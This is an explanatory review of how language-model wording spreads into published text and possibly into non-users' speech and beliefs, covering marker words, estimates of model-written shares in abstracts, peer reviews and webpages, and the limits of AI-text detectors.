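# Measuring how model outputs spread into the writing and beliefs of people who do not use the models

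## What does it mean for a model to influence someone who does not use it?

A large language model ("model" for short) is a computer system that learns from a vast amount of text and writes new text in response to requests. The best-known examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most research on how models affect people has studied their users. But users publish what they write, send it to colleagues and talk about it, so a model can also affect people who have never opened a chatbot. Second-hand influence is this kind of effect, which reaches a person through other people or the text they publish.

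Suppose a transport planner who has never used a chatbot asks in a meeting for a "meticulous" traffic count and argues that a wider road will only fill up again within a few years. She picked up both the word and the argument from a colleague, who got them from ChatGPT when he asked it to draft a briefing note last month. Nobody in the meeting mentions ChatGPT, and the planner doesn't know it played any part.

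The case is a chain, and a study would have to observe something different at each link:

1. The model favours a word or a view. One answer proves little, so researchers compare many outputs with what people write on the same subject. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, had models edit thousands of human texts, then scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the edited versions than in the originals.
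2. A user publishes the word or view, or repeats it. Here a study needs to know who used a model and for what, from chat records, from the user's own account or from an estimate based on the wording.
3. A non-user meets it. This takes a record of what the person read and whom they talked to, along with good evidence that they really are a non-user.
4. The non-user adopts it. The term for this is uptake: the person uses the word, or holds the view, in their own unaided speech, writing or judgement. A study has to measure them before and after, with no model and no model-written text to hand.
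5. The non-user passes it on. The sign would be a change in somebody further along, whose only contact with the word or view ran through the non-user.

The evidence is weaker for the later links in the chain. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, a theoretical paper on language change, finds support for only some links: models use linguistic features in different proportions from people, and people pick up some of the models' words. Yakura and colleagues simulate the spread to people with no direct contact with a model. In their simulation, speakers in a network copy their neighbours' choice of word, except for one speaker who never changes. When that speaker has a great many connections, as a popular chatbot does, its word spreads much further than an ordinary speaker's would and reaches speakers with no direct connection to it. The simulation assumes this copying, so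 whether real non-users copy in this way still has to be tested.

### Why models have favourite words

Marker words are words that models use far more often than people did before ChatGPT, even though models learn from human writing. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 of them, such as "delves" and "underscores". ChatGPT used these words more than scientists did. The words also became much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024, and Juzek and Ward found no explanation for the increase in science or world events.

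Juzek and Ward then looked for a cause. The 21 words were much rarer in scientific abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's output. This counts against the idea that ChatGPT simply reproduces the proportions of its training text, although outsiders do not know exactly what that text contains. They also found no evidence that the design of the software was the cause.

The marker words may come from a later stage of training, in which developers show people two or more answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the answers that people prefer. To test this, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before this stage and one from after it. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The adjective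 "nuanced" went from 0.6 uses per million words in the earlier version to 51.4 in the later one, and the verb "underscore" went from 4.3 to 124.9. The later version used 814 different words significantly more often than the earlier one did, and it used 813 of those more often than the scientists had in the real second halves.

So the model comes to favour these words after its initial training. The comparison doesn't show that feedback alone is responsible, because the later version had also gone through instruction tuning (training to follow requests) and safety training. Juzek and Ward therefore imitated the feedback stage. They recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South, where technology companies often hire their raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one of which contained more of the suspect words. After careless participants were removed,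 the rest chose the abstract with more of those words 52.4% of the time.

Even such a slight preference could matter, since training on a very large number of comparisons may magnify it. But the result is less certain than it looks. The paper also includes a regression that allows for differences between raters and between pairs, but it tests the estimate against zero, when the relevant benchmark is 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which leaves an even split within the margin of error. And in the pairs where the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", the word that had risen most, raters preferred that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Human feedback remains the most plausible source of the marker words, mainly because of the before-and-after comparison.

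The explanation may apply to more than single words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines a sentence pattern in which the writer rejects one description to assert a stronger one ("this isn't a road, it's a lifeline"). It says human feedback is probably the decisive reason models overuse the pattern, but acknowledges that this is an inference from the work on single words. As for views, the experiments in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) showed that the later stages of training amplify imbalances of opinion already present in the training text. A model can also pass its preferences to another model trained on its output. The planner's argument about roads could therefore have the same kind of origin as her adjective.

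The words that models favour change from one version to the next. Yakura and colleagues found that "delve" was at or near the top of the list for early versions of ChatGPT's model, but that most of this preference had disappeared by GPT-5. A word is therefore a good marker of model influence only while the models in use still favour it.

### Through text and through people

A word or view can reach a non-user from a model by two main routes. In the first, the non-user reads something that a model wrote or edited, such as a report, an email or a webpage. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing in one in ten of the 10,000 webpages sampled in July 2026. The person who sent or published the text need not have absorbed any of it, or even have read it carefully.

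The other route is conversation, in which a user picks up a word from the model and a listener then picks it up from the user. There is good experimental evidence for the first step. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The players then spent three minutes on unrelated tasks and described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's synonym 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because all the players had dealt with the chatbot directly, the experiment doesn't show whether their friends would pick up "mug" from them.

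The routes also differ in how much evidence they leave. Published text can reach thousands of readers and remains available for counting, while most talk goes unrecorded. But in talk the listener knows the speaker, which may matter much more for accepting an argument than for picking up an adjective.

Text is easy to collect, but counting marker words in documents does not measure influence on people. Suppose "meticulous" appears in a report under the planner's name. She may have chosen the word herself, pasted it in with a paragraph from her colleague's note, or had a co-author who ran the draft through a chatbot. Only the first would be uptake. Han points out that written data alone cannot separate a model's help with a text from a change in the writer, so researchers have turned to unscripted speech. Several marker words became more common on podcasts after ChatGPT's release, though the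 speakers' own use of chatbots is unknown.

Word counts can also miss influence. People may start to avoid a word once they associate it with AI, in which case the models have caused the count to fall. The count also falls when a new version of a model stops producing the word, and the two causes are hard to tell apart when they coincide. Word counts are also an unreliable measure of opinion. The planner could say "meticulous" without changing any of her views, or she could adopt the argument about roads and put it entirely in her own words, which no word count would detect. Han makes the general point that people who sound more alike do not necessarily think more alike, and that a claim about thinking needs its own measurements.

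### Who counts as a non-user

"Non-user" can mean several things, and the definition a study chooses determines what it can show. The strictest definition is a person who has never used a model. Such people are getting harder to find, and researchers mostly have to rely on self-reports to identify them.

In a looser sense, a non-user is someone who did not use a model for the text or judgement under study. The planner's colleague is a non-user in this sense whenever he speaks in a meeting. If he says "meticulous" there, he has taken up the word, but quite possibly from his own earlier chats with a model, in which case the influence is first-hand but delayed. Proving that someone wrote a text without a model therefore does not prove that the model's influence on them was second-hand.

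Some people who do not use chatbots also read a model's output without choosing to, most commonly in the summary at the top of a page of search results. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 51% said they do not use chatbots, while 60% said they read AI summaries in search results and another 10% were not sure. Because 51% and 60% add up to 111%, at least 11% of adults read these summaries but do not use chatbots, which is more than a fifth of non-users. A study that sorts its participants by asking "Do you use a chatbot?" will wrongly treat these people as unexposed.

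Exposure has probably grown since then. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults saw these summaries at least sometimes in August 2026, while 9% could not say how often they did.

The half of the population that avoids chatbots differs from users in ways that also shape how people speak and what they believe, so it is not a ready-made comparison group. The clearest difference is age: 77% of adults aged 65 and over do not use chatbots, against 34% of those under 30. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also reports a difference by income, with chatbot use at 41% among lower-income adults and 66% among upper-income adults. Party makes almost no difference (49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats, including those who lean toward each party).

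Users and non-users also differ in their attitudes. In *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% gave worry about their personal information, and 45% gave distrust of the chatbots' accuracy. People who distrust chatbots may resist anything that sounds like one, and would then show less second-hand influence than others in their position. But they may also take in the same material readily when it comes from a friend, so neither outcome should be assumed.

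The group of non-users is also changing. In 2024, when Pew worded the question a little differently, 66% of adults did not use chatbots. The people who have started since then are probably not typical of the 2024 non-users, so comparing non-users in 2024 with non-users in 2026 partly means comparing different people.

### What would have happened anyway

Even a perfect record of the planner's reading and conversations would not show how much the models influenced her. "Meticulous" is an old word, and she might have used it anyway. Long before chatbots existed, planners were arguing that wider roads fill up, and she could have read that in a newspaper. The models' influence on her is the difference between what she said and what she would have said without them, which is called the counterfactual. No one can observe the counterfactual, so every study has to estimate it, and much of the disagreement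 over results comes from differences in how studies do this.

Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT is the simplest method, but a poor one. Almost all of the words that models overuse were already becoming more common, as Juzek and Ward (2025) note, so some of the later rise would have come anyway. For their podcast data, Yakura and colleagues used a synthetic control. They built a weighted average of other words' frequencies that had tracked a marker word's frequency until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and treated the gap that opened afterwards as the effect. This works only if models did not change how often people used the comparison words. They chose words that models neither favour nor avoid, but accept that they cannot rule out some interference.

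Random assignment gives an experiment its counterfactual. In the picture game, each player encountered a randomly chosen synonym, so the players who encountered "cup" show what those who encountered "mug" would have said without it.

Neither estimate measures the effect on non-users alone. The podcast figures mix speakers who use chatbots with speakers who don't, and everyone in the picture game had talked to the chatbot. For the planner, the right comparison would be with similar people whose colleagues do not use chatbots. But people whose colleagues do not use chatbots probably differ from her in age, income or line of work, and they too read webpages and search summaries that a model has written.

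## How much published text has passed through a model?

How often the transport planner encounters a model's wording depends on the model-written share of what she reads. This share is the fraction of a body of text that a model wrote or substantially edited. Authors often don't disclose that they used a model, so researchers estimate the share from the wording of the texts.

Most of the estimates rest on the same piece of arithmetic. Choose a feature of wording, such as whether an abstract contains the word "crucial", and call the model-written share *a*. If a fraction *h* of human-written abstracts have the feature, and a fraction *m* of model-written ones do, then the fraction of all abstracts with the feature is

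*q* = (1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × *m*

and solving for *a* gives

*a* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

Counting gives *q*, but *h* and *m* are harder to get because nobody knows for certain which recent abstracts have passed through a model. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain these two numbers.

### Excess vocabulary

During the COVID pandemic, statisticians estimated excess mortality by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to words in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They recorded which words appeared in each of the 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. For every reasonably common word, they drew a straight line through its frequencies in 2021 and 2022 and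 extended it to 2024 to estimate *h*, the frequency the word would have had that year without models. They left 2023 out of the projection because models might already have affected word use that year.

The share of abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher in 2024 than the line predicted. If nothing else made the word more common, at least 5.2% of abstracts must have gone through a model. The true share could be much higher, since models don't put "potential" in every abstract, and some of the abstracts they edited would have contained it anyway. In the notation above, the gap *q* − *h* equals *a* × (*m* − *h*). Because *m* − *h* is at most 1, *a* must be at least as large as the gap.

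A single word gives only a weak lower bound on the share of abstracts that passed through a model. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected, but still too rare to account for many abstracts. Kobak and colleagues therefore counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. With a list of 291 rarer words, the share of such abstracts was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. With ten hand-picked common words ("across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial", "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within"), it was 13.4 points higher. The two lists have no words in common, so the agreement is reassuring. The average of the two gives the study's best-known estimate, that models processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year.

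The argument that models caused the change rests on a comparison with earlier upheavals. Ebola and Zika each brought a sharp rise in a few words, and by 2021 the pandemic had lifted 190 words well above their expected frequencies. Nearly all of those were content words, like "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, 454 words were well above their expected frequencies, and 379 of them were style words, mostly verbs. A new disease or research topic would not lead thousands of biologists to start using "showcasing" in the same year. The gap for the style words in 2024 was also about twice the combined gap of 6.9 points in 2021 for four pandemic words, including "covid" and "coronavirus".

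The lower bound ranged from about 5% in the United Kingdom and Australia to about 20% in China, South Korea and Taiwan, and reached 41% for computational papers from China. It was 7% in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Some of this variation must reflect real differences in use, but some may come from editing. Native English speakers may use ChatGPT as often as others but delete words like "delves" before submitting, and the method would then miss their papers. Kobak and colleagues therefore suspected the true overall share was closer to the highest figures, above 30%.

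*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier study, confirms that 13.5% was much too low. A model can't add a marker word to abstracts that would have contained it anyway, so those abstracts can't contribute to the gap between the word's observed and expected frequency. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these" (*q*), against an expected 33% (*h*). The 17-point excess must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so at least 17/67 of them, or 25%, went through a model. This raises the lower bound from *q* − *h* to (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*).

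That is still a lower bound, because it assumes that every model-edited text contains the word. To make the assumption nearly true, Holzwarth and colleagues lengthened the list until almost every model-edited text would contain at least one word on it. They then used the highest bound they could reach as an estimate of the share itself. On simulated collections of 100,000 texts with a known share, the estimates were always within two percentage points of the correct value.

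In 1.19 million full papers from PubMed Central, an open collection of biomedical articles, the method detected signs of model use in 31% of abstracts from 2024, 53% from 2025 and 68% from December 2025. For whole papers, the figures were 52%, 77% and 89%.

The 89% figure includes papers in which a model worked on any part of the text, however small. To compare text of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues also sampled random stretches of 255 words, about the length of an abstract. They estimated that in December 2025 a model had worked on 68% of the stretches from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. These figures are closer than the 89% to what a reader would find on opening a paper at random.

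The whole-paper estimate may also be somewhat high. The study compared countries using a fixed word list, and 83% of papers in 2022 already contained a word on it, so the estimate from that list depends on the other 17%. Those papers came disproportionately from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and authors there also use models more. The 2025 estimates are 72% for those countries and 37% for mainly English-speaking ones. Averaging the two, weighted by the number of papers in each group, gives about 61%, but applying the list to all the papers at once gives 68%. The 89% is probably biased upward too, perhaps by several points.

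A second weakness of every method that relies on older writing is that people's own habits may have changed since then. The straight line for *h*, for example, runs three years past its last data point. Even so, surveys also suggest that model use is widespread. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, which Holzwarth and colleagues cite, over 70% of respondents said they used models for help with writing.

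Engineering is closer to what the planner reads. *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (Sanger and Maurer, 2026) applied the original version of the method to 149,452 abstracts that the American Society of Civil Engineers published between 2000 and 2025. It estimated the share at 15.3% in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. "Underscore" was about 27 times as common in 2025 as its earlier trend predicted. By comparison, "sustainable" was at most about twice as common as its trend predicted, even during the field's long turn towards sustainability.

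In the final step, Sanger and Maurer compared 2025 with the actual level in 2022 instead of projecting the earlier trend forward. This makes the 26.9% too high, because many of the words were already becoming more common. They also used the plain gap without dividing it by 1 − *h*, which makes the figure too low. The second error is probably larger, since the corrected biomedical figure for 2024 is more than twice the uncorrected one.

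### The mixture method

Unlike the excess vocabulary method, which works without knowing *m*, the mixture method estimates *m* by having a model write the kind of text being studied. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* to study peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. They used public reviews from four artificial intelligence conferences.

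They began with reviews from before ChatGPT, which people must have written. They then gave a model the papers under review, along with the instructions that the human reviewers had received, and had it write reviews of its own. For each adjective they counted how often it appeared in the human sentences and in the model's. These counts let them work out how probable any given sentence *x* would be if a person had written it, *P*(*x*), and if the model had, *Q*(*x*). The real reviews from after ChatGPT's release were a mixture in unknown proportions, so they looked for the value of *a* that made the whole collection most probable, which is the one that maximises

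log[(1 − *a*) × *P*(*x*) + *a* × *Q*(*x*)]

summed over all the sentences.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that "commendable" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 30 of every 1,000 model sentences. If it appears in 4 of every 1,000 sentences in the new reviews, the arithmetic from the start of the section puts the share of model sentences at (4 − 1) / (30 − 1), or about 10%. The method in effect does this for all the adjectives together, without classifying individual sentences, and gives the most weight to the adjectives that best distinguish model sentences from human ones.

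Liang and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for four conferences. At ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, the estimate rose from 1.6% for the last reviews before ChatGPT to 10.6% for the 2024 conference. It rose from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS and from 2.4% to 6.5% at CoRL, a robotics conference. The highest estimate, 16.9%, was for EMNLP, a language technology conference that had no earlier reviews for comparison. The researchers found no significant rise in reviews for 15 Nature group journals.

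The true values behind the earlier figures of 1.6% to 2.4% were close to zero, so those figures show how large the method's error can be. When the researchers mixed human and model-written reviews in known proportions, their estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. The rise at ICLR and NeurIPS is much larger than these errors.

"Substantially modified" covers several kinds of use. When the researchers had ChatGPT correct only the spelling and grammar of old reviews, the estimate hardly moved. When they cut reviews down to outlines and had a model expand them into full reviews, the method counted the result as model text. The method therefore can't distinguish a reviewer who reads a paper closely and has ChatGPT turn their notes into paragraphs from one who uploads the paper and copies the answer. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) makes this point about the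 6.5% to 16.9% estimate, which measures the proportion of text and not how many reviewers handed over their scientific judgement. However, the estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, and in reviews from people who expressed low confidence or took less part in the later discussion, which hints at haste.

The weak point of the method is the sample of model text, because researchers have to guess which models people used and what they asked for. The estimate can depend heavily on that guess. Holzwarth and colleagues compare two mixture studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024, whose estimates were 18% and 35%.

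### Detectors and their mistakes

Newer figures for peer review mostly come from detectors, which are classifiers that estimate from a text's wording whether a model wrote or edited it. Developers train them on texts produced with and without a model, and the detectors learn patterns of word choice and sentence structure that nobody has to list in advance. Researchers then count the documents they flag.

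Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on human reviews from 2021 and on reviews they generated with the DeepSeek model. They applied it to about 2,000 ICLR reviews a year and to a smaller number from the journal *Nature Communications*. Pangram, a company that sells detectors, ran its own on the reviews for ICLR 2026.

| Reviews | Source | What the figure counts | Share |
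|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Liang and colleagues, mixture method | Text substantially modified | 10.6% |
| ICLR 2024 | Shen and Wang, detector | Reviews classed as AI-generated | 7.3% |
| ICLR 2025 | Shen and Wang, detector | Reviews classed as AI-generated | 20.0% |
| ICLR 2026 | Pangram, detector | Reviews classed as fully AI-generated | 21% |
| *Nature Communications* 2025 | Shen and Wang, detector | Reviews classed as AI-generated | 12.3% |

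The two most recent ICLR figures come from different detectors, so they are not evidence that use has levelled off. Pangram also found some AI involvement, counting reviews that a model had only edited, in more than half of the 2026 reviews. The journal figure is perhaps more surprising, because the same detector flagged just 1.7% of *Nature Communications* reviews in 2024. The earlier study found no rise in the Nature journals, but one seems to have come a year or two later.

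Shen and Wang's detector flagged only 2 of the 3,824 ICLR reviews from 2022 and 2023, nearly all of which must have been written by people, so it produces few false positives. It is much less clear how many model-written reviews it misses, because all its examples of model text came from one model with one prompt, and reviews written with ChatGPT or Gemini may differ. Shen and Wang's percentages therefore probably underestimate the total share of model-assisted reviews.

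Reviewers' own accounts also suggest wide use of models. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports a survey with 1,486 responses from ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, which had randomly assigned reviewers to a stricter or a looser policy on models. Of the respondents under the stricter policy, 22.5% admitted to some use, and of those under the looser one, 36.5% admitted to at least one use that it did not allow. ICLR let reviewers use models for 2026 if they disclosed it, so a flagged review there was not necessarily a breach.

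A detector's score can also mislead readers who take it literally. NeurIPS (2026) announced that 273 of the 969 submissions to its position paper track (28.2%) scored 100% on Pangram's detector. The software divides a paper into passages, and the score is the percentage of passages it classifies as AI-generated. As NeurIPS explained, a score of 100% means that people used AI substantially in many parts of the paper, not that a model wrote every word.

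Pew Research Center used an open version of the same company's detector to study ordinary webpages. It took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. The detector scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and Pew counted a page as showing signs of AI authorship if it scored at least 0.2. In July 2026, 10% of pages met that threshold.

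In the snapshots from 2021 and 2022, the detector flagged about 1% of pages. Hardly anyone was publishing AI text then, so nearly all of these must be false positives. At that rate, false positives would make up about a tenth of the flagged pages when the detector flags 10% of all pages, but about half when it flags 2%.

The formula from the start of the section shows why. Here the feature is being flagged by the detector, *h* is the false-positive rate, and *m* is the proportion of AI pages that the detector catches. If it catches them all, 10% of pages flagged means a true share of (10 − 1) / (100 − 1), or 9.1%. If it catches only 80%, the share is (10 − 1) / (80 − 1), or 11.4%. In early 2023, by contrast, the detector flagged 1.6% of .com pages, and about two-thirds of those were probably mistakes. False positives also matter for some of the lowest recent figures. On .edu sites the detector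 flagged 1.0% of pages in 2026, compared with about 0.5% before ChatGPT, so perhaps half of the flagged pages are mistakes. It flagged 9.4% of pages on .com sites and 4.6% on .org sites.

Detectors are much better at estimating a total than at classifying a single page. With the July 2026 figures, about one flagged page in eleven would be human work. Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with the first detector on 96% of them. Most pages are obviously human, so the two would agree on those however they classified the rest. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for this and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. If the two detectors flagged about the same number of pages, more than a third of the pages flagged by one would have passed the other. Their totals were still close because disagreements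 in opposite directions cancel out.

A sample of the web also includes many pages older than ChatGPT, which lower the total. Among pages that appeared after its release, the detector flagged 35% in July 2026. This figure is less reliable than the 10%, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date that software can read, and Pew Research Center warns that these pages are not a random subset of the web. News articles and blog posts, for example, may be more likely to have a date than product pages. But a separate study of new websites in the Internet Archive also found 35%.

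### Counting the words themselves

Some studies count words and punctuation typical of model output but don't estimate the share of text that has passed through a model. Pew Research Center found that on webpages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in 2026. Oxford commas (the comma before "and" in a list) rose from 34 to 56. A set of 27 words and phrases typical of model output, including "delve", "tapestry" and "testament", rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words, and the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4.

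These features rose at different times. The favoured words increased mostly in 2023 and were slightly less common in 2026 than in late 2025. Em dashes barely changed until 2025 and then nearly doubled. Because models' writing style changes between versions, a study that follows one feature could easily get both the timing and the size of the change wrong. The favoured words also include everyday ones such as "key" and "significant", whose frequency can change for many other reasons.

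Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, extended this kind of count to news. He had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini complete up to 100,000 half-sentences per language from the news of 2020 and 2021, much as he and Ward had done with medical abstracts. He then compared the model's endings with the journalists' own to list the words that the model overuses most. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and in 16 of the originals. Finally, he compared how often each language's top 20 words appeared in news from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024.

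On average, the model's words became 15.1% more common, rising in 26 languages and falling in 8. That could reflect a change in the news or in the mix of newspapers, so Juzek also chose 20 baseline words in each language that the model and the journalists used about equally often. These became 4.5% less common on average, and in 28 of the 34 languages the model's words rose relative to the baseline words. The baseline accounts for changes that affect all words alike, but not for events that favour particular words. For instance, the English list includes "conservationist", which would become more common with any run of stories about wildlife.

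The increase is also small compared with the model's overuse of these words. If one news sentence in a hundred had come from a model that used "emphasize" as often as GPT-4.1-mini does, the word would have become about four times as common. An average rise of 15% suggests either that models wrote very little of the news in 2023 and 2024, or that journalists used them in ways that added fewer of these words. GPT-4.1-mini is also newer than the articles, so the words it overuses may differ somewhat from those overused by the models journalists had at the time.

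Others doubt that the changes in vocabulary are substantial, even in science, where they are largest. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines. They reduced the 20,000 most common English words to 14,484 basic forms and tested whether the trend in each one changed after 2022. 796 words surged, including "underscore" and "establish", while 199 declined, mostly plain words such as "good" and "happen". Another 71 rose and then fell, including "delve", which peaked in 2024 and dropped steeply in 2025. The changes were greatest in computer science and close to zero in mathematics.

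That makes 1,066 words, which Bekkerman and colleagues call negligible beside the tens of millions of different words in the papers. The comparison is unfair because they never tested those tens of millions, which must be largely names, technical codes and misspellings. Of the words they did test, 7% changed. Miletić and Falk (2026) found a higher proportion using a different test and a different set of papers. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, they compared 37,760 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that 13% of the words shared by the two periods had changed significantly in frequency. But models didn't cause all of these changes. "Embedding" became rarer and "prompt" more common because the field had moved on to new methods.

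The list of affected words could be short even if a very high share of papers had passed through a model, because a model that edits a paper keeps most of the author's words and tends to add the same new ones each time. Even if every paper went through a model, the number of words with a changed trend might still be about a thousand. The short list does matter for how strongly readers are exposed. In the 89% of biomedical papers that show signs of a model, they still see mostly the author's own vocabulary, with some of the verbs and adjectives replaced.

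### From texts to readers

A share of documents is also different from a share of what people read. Pew Research Center sampled pages without regard to how many people visit them, so a page on an abandoned shopping site counted as much as a newspaper's front page. The web archive it drew on largely misses pages behind a paywall or login, and it contains no emails or internal reports, which probably make up most of what the planner reads at work. A peer review usually has a handful of readers, all researchers.

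The estimates therefore give a rough idea of how much of what a person reads may have passed through a model. If the planner read civil engineering abstracts from 2025, about a quarter of them, probably more, would have done so. Sanger and Maurer had no data on the people who read those abstracts, so their figures cannot show whether any reader began to write or think differently.

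## Can a change in people's own writing be separated from text the models wrote?

Studies of the model-written share treat an unexplained rise in marker words as text that a model wrote or edited. But some of the rise could come from people who have picked up the words and now type them unaided. The formula from the previous section shows why the two are hard to tell apart:

*q* = (1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × *m*

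Here *q* is how often a word appears in all text, *h* is how often it appears in people's unaided writing, *m* is how often it appears in model text, and *a* is the share of text that models wrote. Second-hand influence from models on people's wording would change *h*. Most estimates of *a* take *h* from writing that predates ChatGPT and assume that models have not changed *h* since.

Suppose "meticulous" appeared 10 times per 100,000 words in planning reports before ChatGPT. Models use it 60 times per 100,000 words, and it now appears 20 times. If planners' own habits have not changed, the model-written share is (20 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 20%. If planners now use the word 13 times per 100,000 words in their unaided writing, the share is (20 − 13) / (60 − 13), or about 15%. Both answers fit the count exactly, and so do many others:

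| Unaided use now, per 100,000 words | Model-written share that gives a count of 20 |
|---|---|
| 8 (people avoid the word) | 23% |
| 10 (no change) | 20% |
| 13 | 15% |
| 16 | 9% |
| 20 (all of the rise is uptake) | 0% |

Counting more words doesn't solve the problem, because each new word adds another unknown, which is how often people now use that word themselves. Suppose people have moved a fraction *u* of the way from their old frequency towards the models' frequency, and that *u* is the same for every word. If *h* now stands for the old frequency, the formula becomes

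*q* = *h* + [1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *u*)] × (*m* − *h*)

Different pairs of *a* and *u* produce the same count for every word if they give the same value in the square brackets. In the example, *u* is 6% (3 of the 50 between 10 and 60) and *a* is about 15%, which makes the bracket 20%. A study that ignored uptake would estimate *a* at 20% from every word on its list, and the agreement might well look like confirmation. So uptake remains possible even when two separate word lists give the same estimate, as they did for Kobak and colleagues.

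The way marker words cluster can help distinguish model-written text from a change in planners' own writing. A model that rewrites a report tends to leave several marker words in it, whereas planners who have each picked up one or two would spread them thinly across many reports. This difference is harder to see if the heaviest model users also pick up the most words.

Even a perfect measurement of *h* would not isolate second-hand influence, because *h* also includes what chatbot users write unaided. If half of the planners use chatbots at other times, and their unaided use of "meticulous" has risen from 10 to 16, the average rises to 13 even if the non-users stay at 10.

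### How uptake would distort the estimates

The excess vocabulary method gives a lower bound on the model-written share only if all the extra uses of a word come from models. If some authors had started using "potential" more often in their own writing, Kobak and colleagues' 5.2% bound, which is based on that word, could be too high.

The same applies to the 25% bound that Holzwarth and colleagues calculated from the word "these", which appeared in 50% of abstracts. They expected authors to use the word unaided in 33% of abstracts. If unaided use had instead risen to 36%, the bound would be (50 − 36) / (100 − 36), or 22%.

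Studies that use detectors often assume that a rise in scores comes from machine-written text, not from a change in people's own writing. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) had four models write counterparts to 300 real posts from before ChatGPT. If the models' versions score *S* points higher on average than human posts, the study treats a rise of *δ* points in a community's average score as a rise of *δ*/*S* in the machine-written share. It also subtracts the change in comparison communities, which removes any shift they all share. But if the members of one community had picked up the models' phrasing more than others had, the calculation would count that change in their own writing as an increase in machine-written posts.

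Human writing changes enough to mislead such methods even without any influence from models. Because verified examples of recent human writing are scarce, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested detectors by simulating a world in which models arrived after 2010 and the only human text available for training was from that year. The mixture method classed 2.3% of the human sentences in abstracts from 2010 as AI-generated, and 15.1% of those from 2020. Their own detector recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 as human, but only 73.4% of those from 2020. Hardly any scientists were writing with a model in 2020, so these differences came from ordinary drift in human writing.

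Most current studies deal with gaps shorter than a decade. Even so, when Ren and colleagues trained detectors on text from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025, the conventional detectors estimated an increase in model use more than three times as large as an adaptive method did.

The adaptive method does not need old human text because it learns from known model text and the unlabelled mixture of current abstracts. It assumes that the most model-like items in the mixture come from a model. In the simulation, it correctly identified about 90% of human sentences in both 2010 and 2020. The assumption should hold if people pick up a few words, but would fail if some people came to write just like a model. Pangram's commercial detector gave an estimate close to the adaptive method's, so a large, well-maintained detector may have stayed accurate so far despite the drift.

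Changes in human style can make detectors more or less likely to flag a text as machine-written. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers, each in its original version and in a version revised by a professional human editor. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. The most extreme rates may be due more to badly set thresholds than to style, because the researchers used every detector with its standard settings. Comparing the original and edited versions gives better evidence about style, because the content and the author stay the same. Editing raised the share of manuscripts flagged by the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%, and lowered the share flagged by the detector MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%.

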